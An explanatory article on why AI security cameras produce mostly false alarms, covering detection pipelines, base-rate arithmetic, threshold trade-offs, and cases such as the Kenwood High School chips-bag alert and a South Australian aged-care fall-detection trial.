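# False alarms from AI security cameras and how they lead operators to miss real threats

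## How a camera alert reaches a person

An AI security camera sends video to software as well as, or instead of, a human watcher. The software searches the video for a weapon, an intruder, a fall or something unusual. When it classifies something as a threat, it sends an alert to the operator, the person who decides how to respond. Schools, hospitals, transit agencies and care homes use such systems mostly because one guard may have dozens of screens to watch, and attention fades quickly when nothing happens on any of them.

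Many alerts are false, and in some places nearly all of them are. In a twelve-month trial at two aged care sites in South Australia, the system raised 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events, and staff did not respond to at least one alert for a real fall, according to an official answer to the Parliament of South Australia (2022). The volume of unverified alerts may explain why staff did not respond, but that depends on the many steps between an event on camera and the person who receives the alert.

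### From the scene to the responder

One well-documented alert occurred at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on the evening of October 20, 2025, when a student, Taki Allen, was sitting on a bench with teammates, holding a bag of chips. The school district uses Omnilert software that looks for guns in images from the district's existing cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* puts the number of cameras at over 7,000, while the state's inspector general for education put it at 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner.

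The camera turns light into a stream of still frames. The people who place the cameras and choose which ones feed the software determine what it can detect, and a bad choice can cause it to miss a threat. Omnilert's software was active at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot two schoolmates, killing one. The company confirmed in a statement for Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the gun never came into view of a camera running gun detection.

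Each frame then goes to the detector, a program that draws boxes around parts of the picture and gives each a label, such as "weapon", and a score. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) complain that users can't inspect or tune commercial systems, and they published the code of their own. Their weapon detector is a neural network trained on about 10,000 pictures. Some showed phones, wallets, cards and banknotes, and the training penalized the network whenever it marked one of these as a weapon. No person judges the frame at this stage, so what the detector marks as a weapon depends on the pictures people chose for its training.

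Accounts of what set off the detector at Kenwood still differ. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the chip bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag.

The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that rises the more the picture resembles the weapons in the training set. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of a gun. The developer, installer or customer sets a threshold, the score above which the software treats a detection as worth reporting. Dumitru and Spînu chose thresholds of 0.7 for weapons, 0.40 for fire and 0.55 for smoke. They set the smoke threshold higher than the one for fire because clouds, steam and gray surfaces tend to fool the smoke detector.

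A camera running at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a threshold alone would let through a great many momentary mistakes. Most systems therefore add a rule that groups frames into events, with the aim of raising at most one alert per event. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a system that raises an alert when it classifies at least N_on of the last W frames as robbery. The window is about 0.4 seconds, or ten frames at 25 frames a second. If N_on were seven, three misclassified frames in that window would not trigger an alert. The alarm then stays on until the count drops to a lower number, N_off, so that one event does not produce a string of alerts when the classification wavers. The system saves the clip as evidence when the alarm switches on.

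Dumitru and Spînu use a similar rule, which requires a detection to persist in roughly the same place over several consecutive frames. They tested it for fire and smoke on 49 video clips. The rule reduced the number of false alarms from 13 to one across 25 harmless clips. The software detected all 24 real fires and smoke plumes without the rule and 23 with it, but one missed clip is too few to tell whether the rule or chance was responsible.

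Sometimes the rule defines the threat itself, as well as filtering out noise. In the British Home Office's test videos, one "alarm event" is a vehicle that stays parked in a marked zone longer than a time limit chosen by whoever wrote the rule.

The next step is verification, in which a person looks at a picture or short clip and decides whether the alert is real before anyone goes to the scene. Physical security engineers put great weight on verification. Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017) write in *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a manual for American nuclear sites, that "Detection without assessment is not considered detection."

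Who checks the alerts varies. ZeroEyes employs its own operators, who see a still image with a green box around the supposed gun and either press a "dispatch" button or mark a false positive. The company told Undark that their screens stay blank until the software finds something. Omnilert describes another arrangement, in which the customer's own staff or a hired monitoring firm checks the alert. Baltimore County uses this arrangement. The Kenwood alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety managers and a police liaison had reviewed and canceled it.

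The responder is the person who goes to the scene, such as a police officer, guard or nurse. The Kenwood alert should have stopped when it was cancelled, but it reached police through the school's principal. Fifteen people had received the notification, and the district also sends alerts to school administrators "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the video from a text message, enlarged the image and overlooked the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and police drew their guns on Allen.

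### Four kinds of detector

Pixel-change motion detection is the simplest kind of detection. The software stores one frame, compares its brightness with the next, and raises an alert if a third frame confirms the change. It cannot tell a mouse from a person, and Bowen and colleagues recall early versions that reacted to insects walking across the camera's front glass. Later versions group the changed pixels into a blob and check its size, speed and direction before raising an alert.

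Object detection uses a network trained on labeled pictures to mark particular kinds of object, such as people, dogs or guns, in each frame separately. Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' products use this method. Because the detector doesn't take earlier frames into account, it can give a false detection a high confidence score for a fraction of a second, which is much of the reason for the grouping rule.

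Posture and behavior detection, which includes fall detection, needs movement because the same still picture could come from a hug or a fight. Dumitru and Spînu feed their action model up to 32 frames from a two-second window, and it classifies them as normal, fight or vandalism. Other systems first estimate where a person's joints are and then classify how the resulting stick figure moves. An international standard, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), lists "person down", loitering and intrusion among complex capabilities and treats object classification as a core one.

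Anomaly detection software learns what ordinary footage looks like and flags departures from it, so nobody has to list the threats in advance. *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026) describes one common method, in which a network learns to reconstruct normal scenes and the system treats whatever it reconstructs badly as abnormal. Another method trains the software on whole videos that people have labeled only as containing an incident or not, and the software must infer which segment shows the incident. Unusual events aren't always dangerous, so these systems can also flag harmless ones, such as a brass band in the lobby.

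Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text, have begun to do some of this work. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) lists them among the five main current approaches to anomaly detection. In *VESSI* (2026), a system for police investigators, an officer's question replaces the fixed list of objects, and the model answers it for sampled frames. As with older detectors, the system saves only the "yes" answers that pass a confidence threshold, and a person reviews them.

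### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any detector has four possible outcomes. If a threat is present, the system either raises an alert (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If no threat is present, it either raises an alert (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct silence). Here are invented counts for a site with ten cameras over twenty days.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 8 hits | 2 misses |
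| No threat present | 40 false alarms | 1,960 correct silences |

Four measures come out of this table, and vendors, engineers and journalists mix them up constantly.

- The hit rate is the share of real threats for which the system raises an alert: 8 of 10, or 80%. Engineers also call it recall, sensitivity or probability of detection.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the system flags: 40 of 2,000, or 2%. Some tests count frames instead of events, which can change the figure a great deal.
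- The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of time: 40 over 200 camera-days, or 0.2 per camera per day.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real: 8 of 48, or about 17%.

A system that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless events can still be wrong in five out of six alerts, because harmless events are much more common than threats. Precision and the false alarm rate describe what the operator experiences, but tests tend to report the false positive rate, sometimes under another name. For example, the 4% "false-alarm rate" that Dumitru and Spînu give for fire and smoke is a share of harmless clips, so a guard cannot tell from it how many alerts to expect on a night shift.

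Precision can also be much lower in use than in testing. On test pictures, 94.3% of the weapon detector's detections were correct, but about four in five of those pictures contained a weapon. The Baltimore Banner reports that fewer than 1% of thousands of alerts in Baltimore County since 2023 required a call to the police. The county uses a different product, and whether an alert required a call to the police is only a rough measure of whether the threat was real. Still, most of the gap is probably because hardly anyone in a school is carrying a gun.

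Changing the threshold changes all of these numbers. A lower threshold usually produces more hits and more false alarms, and a higher one produces fewer of both. The camera maker Bosch describes this as the usual trade-off and gives the example of long-distance detection, where the software has to respond to objects only a few pixels in size and so has more chances to raise a false alarm. Reducing false alarms can also remove many hits. When Dumitru and Spînu applied their confidence, size and color filters to still pictures of fire and smoke, the false positive rate fell from 19.4% to 8.9%, and the hit rate fell from 89.7% to 53.6%.

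False alarms have different causes, and sources disagree on what to call them. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), in training notes for security designers, call every alarm without an intruder a nuisance alarm and reserve "false alarm" for those whose source is unknown. If the assessment camera shows a rabbit, the sensor worked correctly and the alarm was a nuisance. Bowen and colleagues also use "nuisance" as the broad term, but for them a false alarm is one that the equipment itself generates, for example through poor design or a failed part. For the person who has to respond, the category that matters is any alert raised when no threat is present, which in everyday language is a false alarm. A nuisance alarm is then a false alarm in which the sensor correctly detected something real but harmless. Many of the South Australian alerts were nuisance alarms in this sense. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’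 aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* quotes an evaluation that traced a high percentage of them to crouching staff, a movement the system was programmed to detect. The distinction matters for repairs because a better lens would not prevent alerts like these.

### From false alarms to missed threats

Security engineers have long assumed that false alarms are dangerous as well as tiresome. According to the Sandia National Laboratories notes, nuisance alarms can degrade detection because of the "cry wolf" syndrome, in which people stop believing the alarm. This claim has two steps that need separate evidence: that false alarms reduce response, and that reduced response lets real threats through.

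Researchers can test whether false alarms reduce response by giving people different numbers of false alarms and measuring how often and how fast they act on the next alert. It is harder to show that reduced response leads operators to miss real threats. An operator who ignores most alerts may be ignoring only obvious false alarms, such as rabbits, and missing no threats. Real events also go unanswered for other reasons, such as a short-staffed night shift or a gun that was out of view of the cameras. To attribute a missed threat to false alarms, researchers have to show that the system raised an alert, that somebody could have acted on it in time, and that nobody did because of earlier false alarms.

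Besides making operators disbelieve alerts, false alarms could delay their responses. *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization*, by Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, models a security system in which alarms queue for the operator's attention. In the model, even low rates of false and nuisance alarms could lengthen the time to detect and respond. The finding doesn't come from observing real guards, but it suggests that even an operator who believed every alert would respond late to some of them.

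People sometimes respond to an alert even after receiving many that needed no response. Before the Kenwood alert, the district's staff had received thousands of others, almost none of which had needed the police. That total doesn't show how many the principal had personally seen, but if repeated alerts simply dulled attention, we would expect the principal to have glanced at the phone and put it away.

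## Why most alerts are false when threats are rare

Where guns are rare enough, even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms, so thousands of alerts with hardly a gun among them don't necessarily mean the detector is bad. This follows from arithmetic and applies to any alarm.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on the hit rate, the false positive rate and how common threats are. Let T be the number of threats per day, N the number of harmless events per day, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate. The system then raises H × T real alerts and F × N false alarms a day, so

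precision = (H × T) / (H × T + F × N)

Suppose a large camera network records one million harmless events a day, such as a person walking past with an object in one hand. A real threat appears once every 100 days, so T, the number of real threats per day, is 0.01. The detector catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the false alarm rate is optimistic, since Dumitru and Spînu's fire and smoke detector wrongly flagged one harmless clip in 25.

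This system raises 10 false alarms a day and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 real alerts a day, or one real alert every 111 days. About one alert in 1,100 is real.

Even if engineers cut false positives tenfold without losing any hits, the system would still raise one false alarm a day, and only about one alert in 110 would be real. Improving the hit rate helps much less. At the original false positive rate, a detector that caught every threat would still produce only one real alert in 1,000. For half the alerts to be real at a 90% hit rate, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 111 million.

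The same formula is easier to grasp as odds:

odds that an alert is real = (H / F) × (T / N)

In the example, H / F is 90,000, so an alert multiplies the odds of a threat by 90,000. That is very strong evidence, but the odds before the alert were one in 100 million, so the odds after it are only about one in 1,100.

At a site with ten alerts a day, one person could check them all in a few minutes, but on average only about one in 1,100 would be real. If threats arrive at random, about one such site in 27 would go a whole year without a real alert.

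Overall accuracy, the share of all events that a system classifies correctly, does not show what share of alerts are false. The detector in the example is 99.999% accurate. A camera that never raised an alert would be 99.999999% accurate at the same site, because its only errors would be the threats it missed.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security, first at a conference in 1999 and then at greater length in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is how common something is, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting a test result. Axelsson's first example is a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

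Axelsson then considered software that searches activity logs for break-ins. A small computer installation might produce a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave traces in ten records each. If the software caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real. Because this share barely depends on the detection rate, Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms. Several of the detectors in published tests had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this target. At those rates, between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would be real.

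Those figures look better than the camera example only because Axelsson assumed two attacks every day. Modern computer security can be much worse. In one large security operations center, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, according to a measurement cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

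Two of Axelsson's caveats also apply to cameras. First, the result depends on what counts as an event. If the false positive rate is one in 100,000 frames, software monitoring a single camera at 25 frames a second would wrongly flag about 22 frames a day before any grouping rule is applied. Second, monitoring tends to grow faster than the threat. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more log records without attracting proportionally more attacks. Similarly, a school district that connects the software to cameras in quiet corridors adds many harmless events and few threats, which lowers precision. Connecting those cameras may still be right, since a gun could appear there.

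### How the threshold trades hits for false alarms

For a given detector, the threshold determines both the hit rate and the false positive rate, so nobody can set the two separately. The standard account of this relationship is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century.

On a chart of a detector's scores, harmless events form one hump and real threats form a second hump to its right. Most harmless events score low, but a few score high, such as a person holding an umbrella at an angle that makes it look like a gun. The humps overlap because a gun half hidden by a sleeve can score lower than that umbrella. The hit rate is the share of real threats that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Lowering the threshold increases both.

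Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the humps are. In the simplest version both are bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Anyone who knows the two rates can calculate it:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the example detector, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.00001) is −4.26, so d′ is about 5.5. A d′ of zero would be no better than chance, while a detector with a d′ of 5.5 could classify 99.7% of events correctly in a test with equal numbers of threats and harmless events. A buyer who saw that result might reasonably expect very few false alarms.

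The table shows what happens to this detector at the example site when someone moves the threshold and changes nothing else.

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms | Hit rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 97% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day | 90% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 a day | 79% | about 1 in 130 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 10 days | 64% | about 1 in 17 |
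| 1 in 100 million | 1 every 100 days | 47% | about 1 in 3 |

Raising the threshold until half the alerts were real would lower the hit rate to about 41%. The earlier example cut false alarms tenfold without lowering the hit rate, but that required a better detector, with a d′ of 6.0. Getting the same cut by raising the threshold lowers the hit rate from 90% to 79%.

Engineers usually plot a detector's hit rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Axelsson explains that every ROC curve runs from a corner where the system flags nothing to one where it flags everything, and that random guessing falls on the straight line between them. When threats are rare, almost all of the curve is useless, so Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis at a false positive rate of 5% to show the weaker intrusion detectors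 and at 0.01% to show the stronger ones.

Real scores don't follow bell curves, and the numbers in the table depend on the highest scores given to harmless objects, where the distribution is hardest to measure. Neural networks sometimes give a harmless object a score close to 1. If that happens often, raising the threshold removes fewer false alarms than the table shows, and the site loses real detections for little benefit.

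### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms it is worth accepting to catch one more threat. Let p be the probability that an event is a threat, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost per event = p × (1 − H) × C_M + (1 − p) × F × C_F

For an event with score x, raising an alert is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. With Bayes' theorem, this condition becomes

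(how often threats score x) / (how often harmless events score x) > β

where β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

The threshold that minimizes expected cost is the score at which the two sides are equal. For bell curves of equal width it lies at

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

measured in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

Rare threats raise the threshold by making the first part of β large, while a very serious miss lowers it by making the second part small. In the example, harmless events outnumber threats by 100 million to one, and the original threshold, with its 10 false alarms a day, is the best choice only if a miss is about 25,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

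Many people would put the ratio much higher for a gun in a school. If a missed gun costs $10 million and a false alarm costs $10 of somebody's time, the ratio is a million to one, β falls to 100, and the best threshold produces about 157 false alarms a day. The hit rate rises from 90% to 97%, which catches one additional threat every 3.7 years but adds nearly 200,000 false alarms over that time. At $10 each, those false alarms cost about $2 million, far less than the $10 million for a missed gun, so the lower threshold is worthwhile on these figures, even though only about one alert in 16,000 is real.

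Under this rule, the system raises an alert whenever the chance of a threat exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M), where C_F is the harm from a false alarm and C_M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. A designer may therefore have intended the system's low precision.

Omnilert describes its product in similar terms in a statement printed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* (2026), saying it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome." A vendor may also weigh missed guns against false alarms differently from its customers, because the vendor gets much of the blame for a missed gun while the school's staff spend time on the false alarms. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* (2026) reports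 that a student wounded at Antioch High School is suing Omnilert over the gun it failed to detect.

The calculation's weak point is that it assigns every false alarm the same $10 cost. That is plausible if somebody glances at a picture and dismisses it, but not if police draw their guns on a student, as they did at Kenwood. A low alert threshold is therefore reasonable only as long as human review stops most false alarms before police respond.

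False alarms may also affect how the operator responds to real alerts. For people at the scene, the hit rate that matters is H multiplied by the chance that the operator acts on a real alert. In the example, lowering the threshold raises H from 90% to 97% but increases false alarms from 10 a day to 157. If the extra alerts made the operator 8% less likely to act on a real one, the lower threshold would leave more threats unanswered than the higher one. The operator can't solve this by treating every alert the same way. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when threats are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

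### What the published counts include

Most public figures on gun detection are counts of alerts, and their meaning depends on the stage of the process at which the alerts were counted.

In Baltimore County, staff at Omnilert's monitoring service check the images that the software flags before school district staff see them. The service filtered out 96% of flagged objects and forwarded the rest to the district, according to the inspector general's findings as reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If each forwarded object produced one alert, then for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

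The well-known "fewer than 1%" is based on alerts that have passed one human review but not yet a second. At Kenwood, Omnilert's personnel verified the image and forwarded it within seconds, a company spokesperson said in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* (2026). The district's safety staff then notify the police only if they validate the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. The figure probably reflects what those staff decided from the pictures, rather than how many guns anyone found.

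WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* (2026) reports that the students suing over the Kenwood incident say the same finding shows that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. That claim goes further than the count, because some alerts, as Matthews notes, involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica being carried to drama class is a nuisance alarm, but a replica that a student is pointing at classmates may well be a threat, even if staff can deal with it without the police. The true precision could also be lower than the count suggests, since police sometimes arrive and find nothing.

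The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That would be almost 8,800 over two years, which fits the "thousands" in the inspector general's report. Each of the 7,000 cameras would average one false alert about every 19 months, which is a very low rate for a single camera. If Omnilert's service had already removed 96% of the flags, the software was producing about 300 a day.

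ZeroEyes also counts alerts only after its own operators have reviewed the images. A company executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that ZeroEyes had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide in 2026 and that more than 160 of them, or about one in 25, had led to police apprehensions. The count leaves out the images that the operators rejected, so it doesn't show how often the software alone is wrong. It may also include alerts about things that nobody believed were guns. A security team member at a Las Vegas school told KTNV that the school had had no real activations but still heard about anything "somewhat suspicious."

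The number of apprehensions can overstate or understate the number of real threats. An apprehension need not lead to an arrest, and police can detain someone who turns out to be unarmed. A person with a real gun may also leave before the police arrive, or may be carrying it legally. ZeroEyes (2026) separately reports more than 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023, but its announcement doesn't explain who confirmed the guns or how. That total covers about three years, while the 4,000 alerts cover less than one, so dividing one by the other would not give a precision either.

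The ZeroEyes figure is not directly comparable with Omnilert's, because one is based on apprehensions and the other on alerts that needed the police. The fourfold gap between them therefore doesn't show that ZeroEyes' alerts are four times as reliable. ZeroEyes also works in hospitals, shopping malls and transit systems, where guns may be more common than in schools. If they are, the precision formula implies that the same detector would have higher precision there, even though it would be no better at recognizing guns.

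Neither count gives a hit rate, because a list of alerts leaves out the threats that raised no alert. The Antioch shooting, for example, would add nothing to Omnilert's alert count. Whether it counts as a miss depends on which guns the hit rate covers. If the gun never came into view, as Omnilert says, a hit rate for visible guns would exclude the shooting, but a hit rate for all guns brought into a school would count it as a miss.

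When a Baltimore County school board member asked in August 2024 for evidence of what the cameras had found, the superintendent replied that the system was mainly a deterrent and offered a report on false alarms (WYPR, 2024). Even a fuller report on real alerts would not have shown how many guns the system was missing, because the number of real alerts is H × T, and the count alone can't be used to work out either factor. Forty real alerts in two years could mean that the system caught 90% of the 44 guns students showed on camera, or 10% of 400.

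## How ordinary scenes set off repeated false alarms

False alarms usually have ordinary causes, such as rain, a shadow, a moth near the lens or a carer bending down. Each kind of detector responds to a different property of the picture, so the causes that matter at a given site depend on the kind installed there. Many causes stay in view or return every evening, so one badly placed camera can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

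### Motion detection

Software that detects motion by comparing each frame with a stored background works properly only if the camera is fixed, the light is constant and the background is still, according to *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), a review of such methods. These conditions rarely hold for long outdoors. TP-Link, a camera maker, warns on its support page *What Should I Do if My VIGI Camera Detects Rain, Snow, Insects* that plants and shadows can also trigger alerts.

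Changes in light cause many of the false alarms. Another camera maker, Arecont Vision, advises installers not to point cameras at the sun or at headlights, and to keep water out of view because it ripples and reflects light. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes how fog makes headlights worse by spreading their light into a halo. Darkness also causes false alarms, because a camera in low light produces random speckle that changes from frame to frame. Indoor scenes are steadier, but Bowen and colleagues warn that low sun through an east- or west-facing window throws moving shadows across the floor. They also warn that opening an outside door on a bright day can trigger an alarm or hide the person coming in.

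When wind shakes a camera, every pixel seems to move. If part of that movement happens to form a pattern, the software can mistake it for somebody walking.

Insects are a particular nuisance at night because they swarm around the infrared lamps built into many cameras, in front of the lens. In a discussion on the trade site IPVM (2017), Brian Rhodes suggested mounting a separate lamp farther away so the insects gather there instead.

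Making the software less sensitive would stop many of these alarms, but it would also miss some intruders. A person in gray against a gray wall hardly changes the picture, unlike a person in a dark suit crossing a bright yard. A distant person who takes up a tenth of the screen's height may fill only 0.25% of the picture. Bowen and colleagues point out that a setting sensitive enough to catch these people will also raise alarms over trivial changes elsewhere.

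*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested software that warns when somebody covers or blinds a camera, using recordings in which nobody did. Simple methods of comparing frames raised many more false alarms on footage with camera shake, bad weather and similar disturbances than on mostly static scenes. The worst method, which compares the overall spread of brightness, raised 46.1 false alarms an hour, or about 1,100 a day. A more elaborate method raised none in 9.09 hours of footage, but that is too little footage to rule out a rate of almost eight per camera per day.

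### Object detection

A network trained to recognize people or guns can ignore most shadows and raindrops because they look like neither. Its false alarms come mainly from objects that resemble the target. In schools, for example, software has flagged a clarinet and a bag of chips as guns. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) attributes false positives to gun-like objects in the background, and missed detections to poor image quality and hands covering the gun.

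Fire and smoke detectors can also mistake harmless scenes for fire or smoke. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) identified the harmless images that two detectors scored highest, including a forest in fog, clouds over mountains, a warm wall lamp in a bedroom and street lights at night. A threshold high enough to exclude these images would also exclude faint smoke.

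Low resolution removes the details that separate a target from its look-alikes. At 15 pixels long, a phone and a small pistol may look like the same dark smudge. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a set of tests on surveillance footage, scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a measure out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The best detector scored 97.5 on large objects and 64.9 on small ones. A network with under a million parameters, small enough for cheap hardware, scored 66.5 on large objects and 23.1 on small ones.

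The camera's viewing angle can matter too. Some software judges an object's size by assuming that things near the top of the picture are farther away, which is wrong for a camera that points straight down from a ceiling. The angle of a person's hand can also matter, as it did at Kenwood.

### Posture and anomaly detection

A fall detector compares a person's movements with a programmed or learned description of a fall, so harmless movements that fit the description cause false alarms. In the South Australian trial, these included carers kneeling to help residents. Reviewers at the consultancy PwC found that people had worried from the start that the programmed events did not match how residents normally moved, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. The system also confused objects with people until the supplier patched it. The health minister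 says in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* that even someone flicking a bin liner triggered the sensors. The system monitored both sound and pictures, and the minister didn't say which had set it off.

A fall detection system can avoid raising an alarm when someone kneels. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* tested a system that combines a camera with force sensors in the floor and requires the person to stay down for a minimum time. Eight participants performed five everyday movements twice each, and the system raised two false alarms in the 80 trials. Both occurred when a participant lay down quickly and heavily, and bending and kneeling caused none. However, the movements were scripted, and people in a care home move in many ways that the test did not cover.

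A trial in a Japanese care home gives a better idea of daily use. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored seven residents with Parkinson's disease or related conditions for 6,272 hours. A ceiling camera measured depth, and software tracked 18 points on the body. The system detected 39 of 74 falls, and 45.3% of its alerts were real. That implies about 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days per room. The 45.3% figure is high for a camera system partly because these residents fell so often.

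Some errors arose before the software judged the posture, when it failed to separate the person from the rest of the infrared picture or put points of the skeleton in the wrong place. After an update to fix these problems, the hit rate was 68%, compared with 40% before, but false alarms were about twice as frequent. Kamo and colleagues tested the two versions on different residents, so the update may not explain either change.

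Anomaly detection has the broadest set of harmless triggers, since anything new can look abnormal. A network that has learned to reconstruct a parking lot in summer may reconstruct the first snowfall badly and flag the whole scene. Moving the camera to another parking lot could have the same effect. The changes can also be brief. *WSCIF* (2025) states that lightning, reflected electric light or the camera's own exposure adjustment could mislead its system, which looks for unusual colors.

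Standard tests can hide this weakness. *Decoupled Appearance and Motion Learning for Efficient Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Video* (2020) noted that the common test sets used footage from similar times of day in clear weather. A good score on them is weak evidence of how a system will perform in winter. The same paper found that comparing compressed descriptions of frames was more robust to such changes than comparing the frames pixel by pixel.

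### Why the same errors keep coming back

Suppose a detector checks 10 frames a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames. It checks 864,000 frames a day and flags 864 of them. If the errors were independent, like separate rolls of a die, requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms. The chance of wrongly flagging three given frames would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the camera would raise a false alarm about once every three years.

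But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Suppose a wrongly flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The same 864 errors then fall into about 86 bursts averaging ten frames each. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the camera raises about 70 false alarms a day. That is roughly 80,000 times as many as with independent errors, even though the error rate per frame is the same.

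The extreme case is a statue that the detector always mistakes for a person. The detector flags all 864,000 frames, so the three-frame rule removes no alarms. If the software repeats an alert every five minutes while a detection lasts, the operator gets 288 alerts a day. If it raises one alert and waits for the scene to clear, the alarm never resets, and an intruder standing beside the statue may not trigger another.

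Dumitru and Spînu found both brief and persistent errors. Their multi-frame rule removed nearly all the false fire and smoke alarms in their clips, so most of those errors must have been brief. Combining frames helped less with license plates. The software read the plate correctly in 22 of 33 clips when it used a single frame, and in 27 when it took a vote across frames. In the other six, it misread characters in almost every frame, for example by confusing 5 with S, so the vote could not correct them.

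Errors also repeat from day to day when neither the camera nor its surroundings move. Several of the false fire alarms in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* came from fixed hillside cameras, where the detector marked a small spot near the horizon. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), which describes a system that finds people by how their clothing reflects light, warns that the system would flag the stock in a clothing store. The same clothes could set off false alarms every day they stayed on display.

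Wildlife researchers use MegaDetector to find animals, people and vehicles in pictures from automatic cameras, but it can flag the same branch again and again. This happens often enough that MegaDetector has a tool for it, the *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination* package. The tool searches each camera's pictures for detection boxes of nearly the same size in nearly the same place, and marks a location as suspicious if it has too many. A person then checks the marked pictures before anything is deleted, because a real animal may also stay in one spot.

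Average false alarm rates can be misleading when the same scenes set off alarms repeatedly. A network of 1,000 cameras that raises 100 false alarms a day averages one per camera every ten days, but a handful of cameras facing trees or statues may produce nearly all of them. The operator then sees the same few scenes repeatedly and might start dismissing alarms from those cameras without checking them properly.

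### Conditions unlike the training data

A detector learns from a particular collection of pictures, and its error rates can change when it processes different ones. Engineers call this distribution shift. It can happen when a company installs the detector at a new site, or when night falls or the weather changes at an existing site.

In fall detection, the shift between training footage and real scenes often starts with the people in the videos. Nabizade, Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) searched 588 records for *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly* and found 11 studies that met their criteria, which included a demonstrated working speed on real hardware. None of the 11 had tested its system on older adults in real conditions, and young volunteers had simulated all the falls. A volunteer dropping onto a mat may move quite differently from an 85-year-old slipping out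 of a wheelchair.

Choosing a newer network may not solve the problem. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors and thermal image datasets, and found that the choice of training images affected performance more than the network's design or size. Even the best combinations missed more than 40% of the drones.

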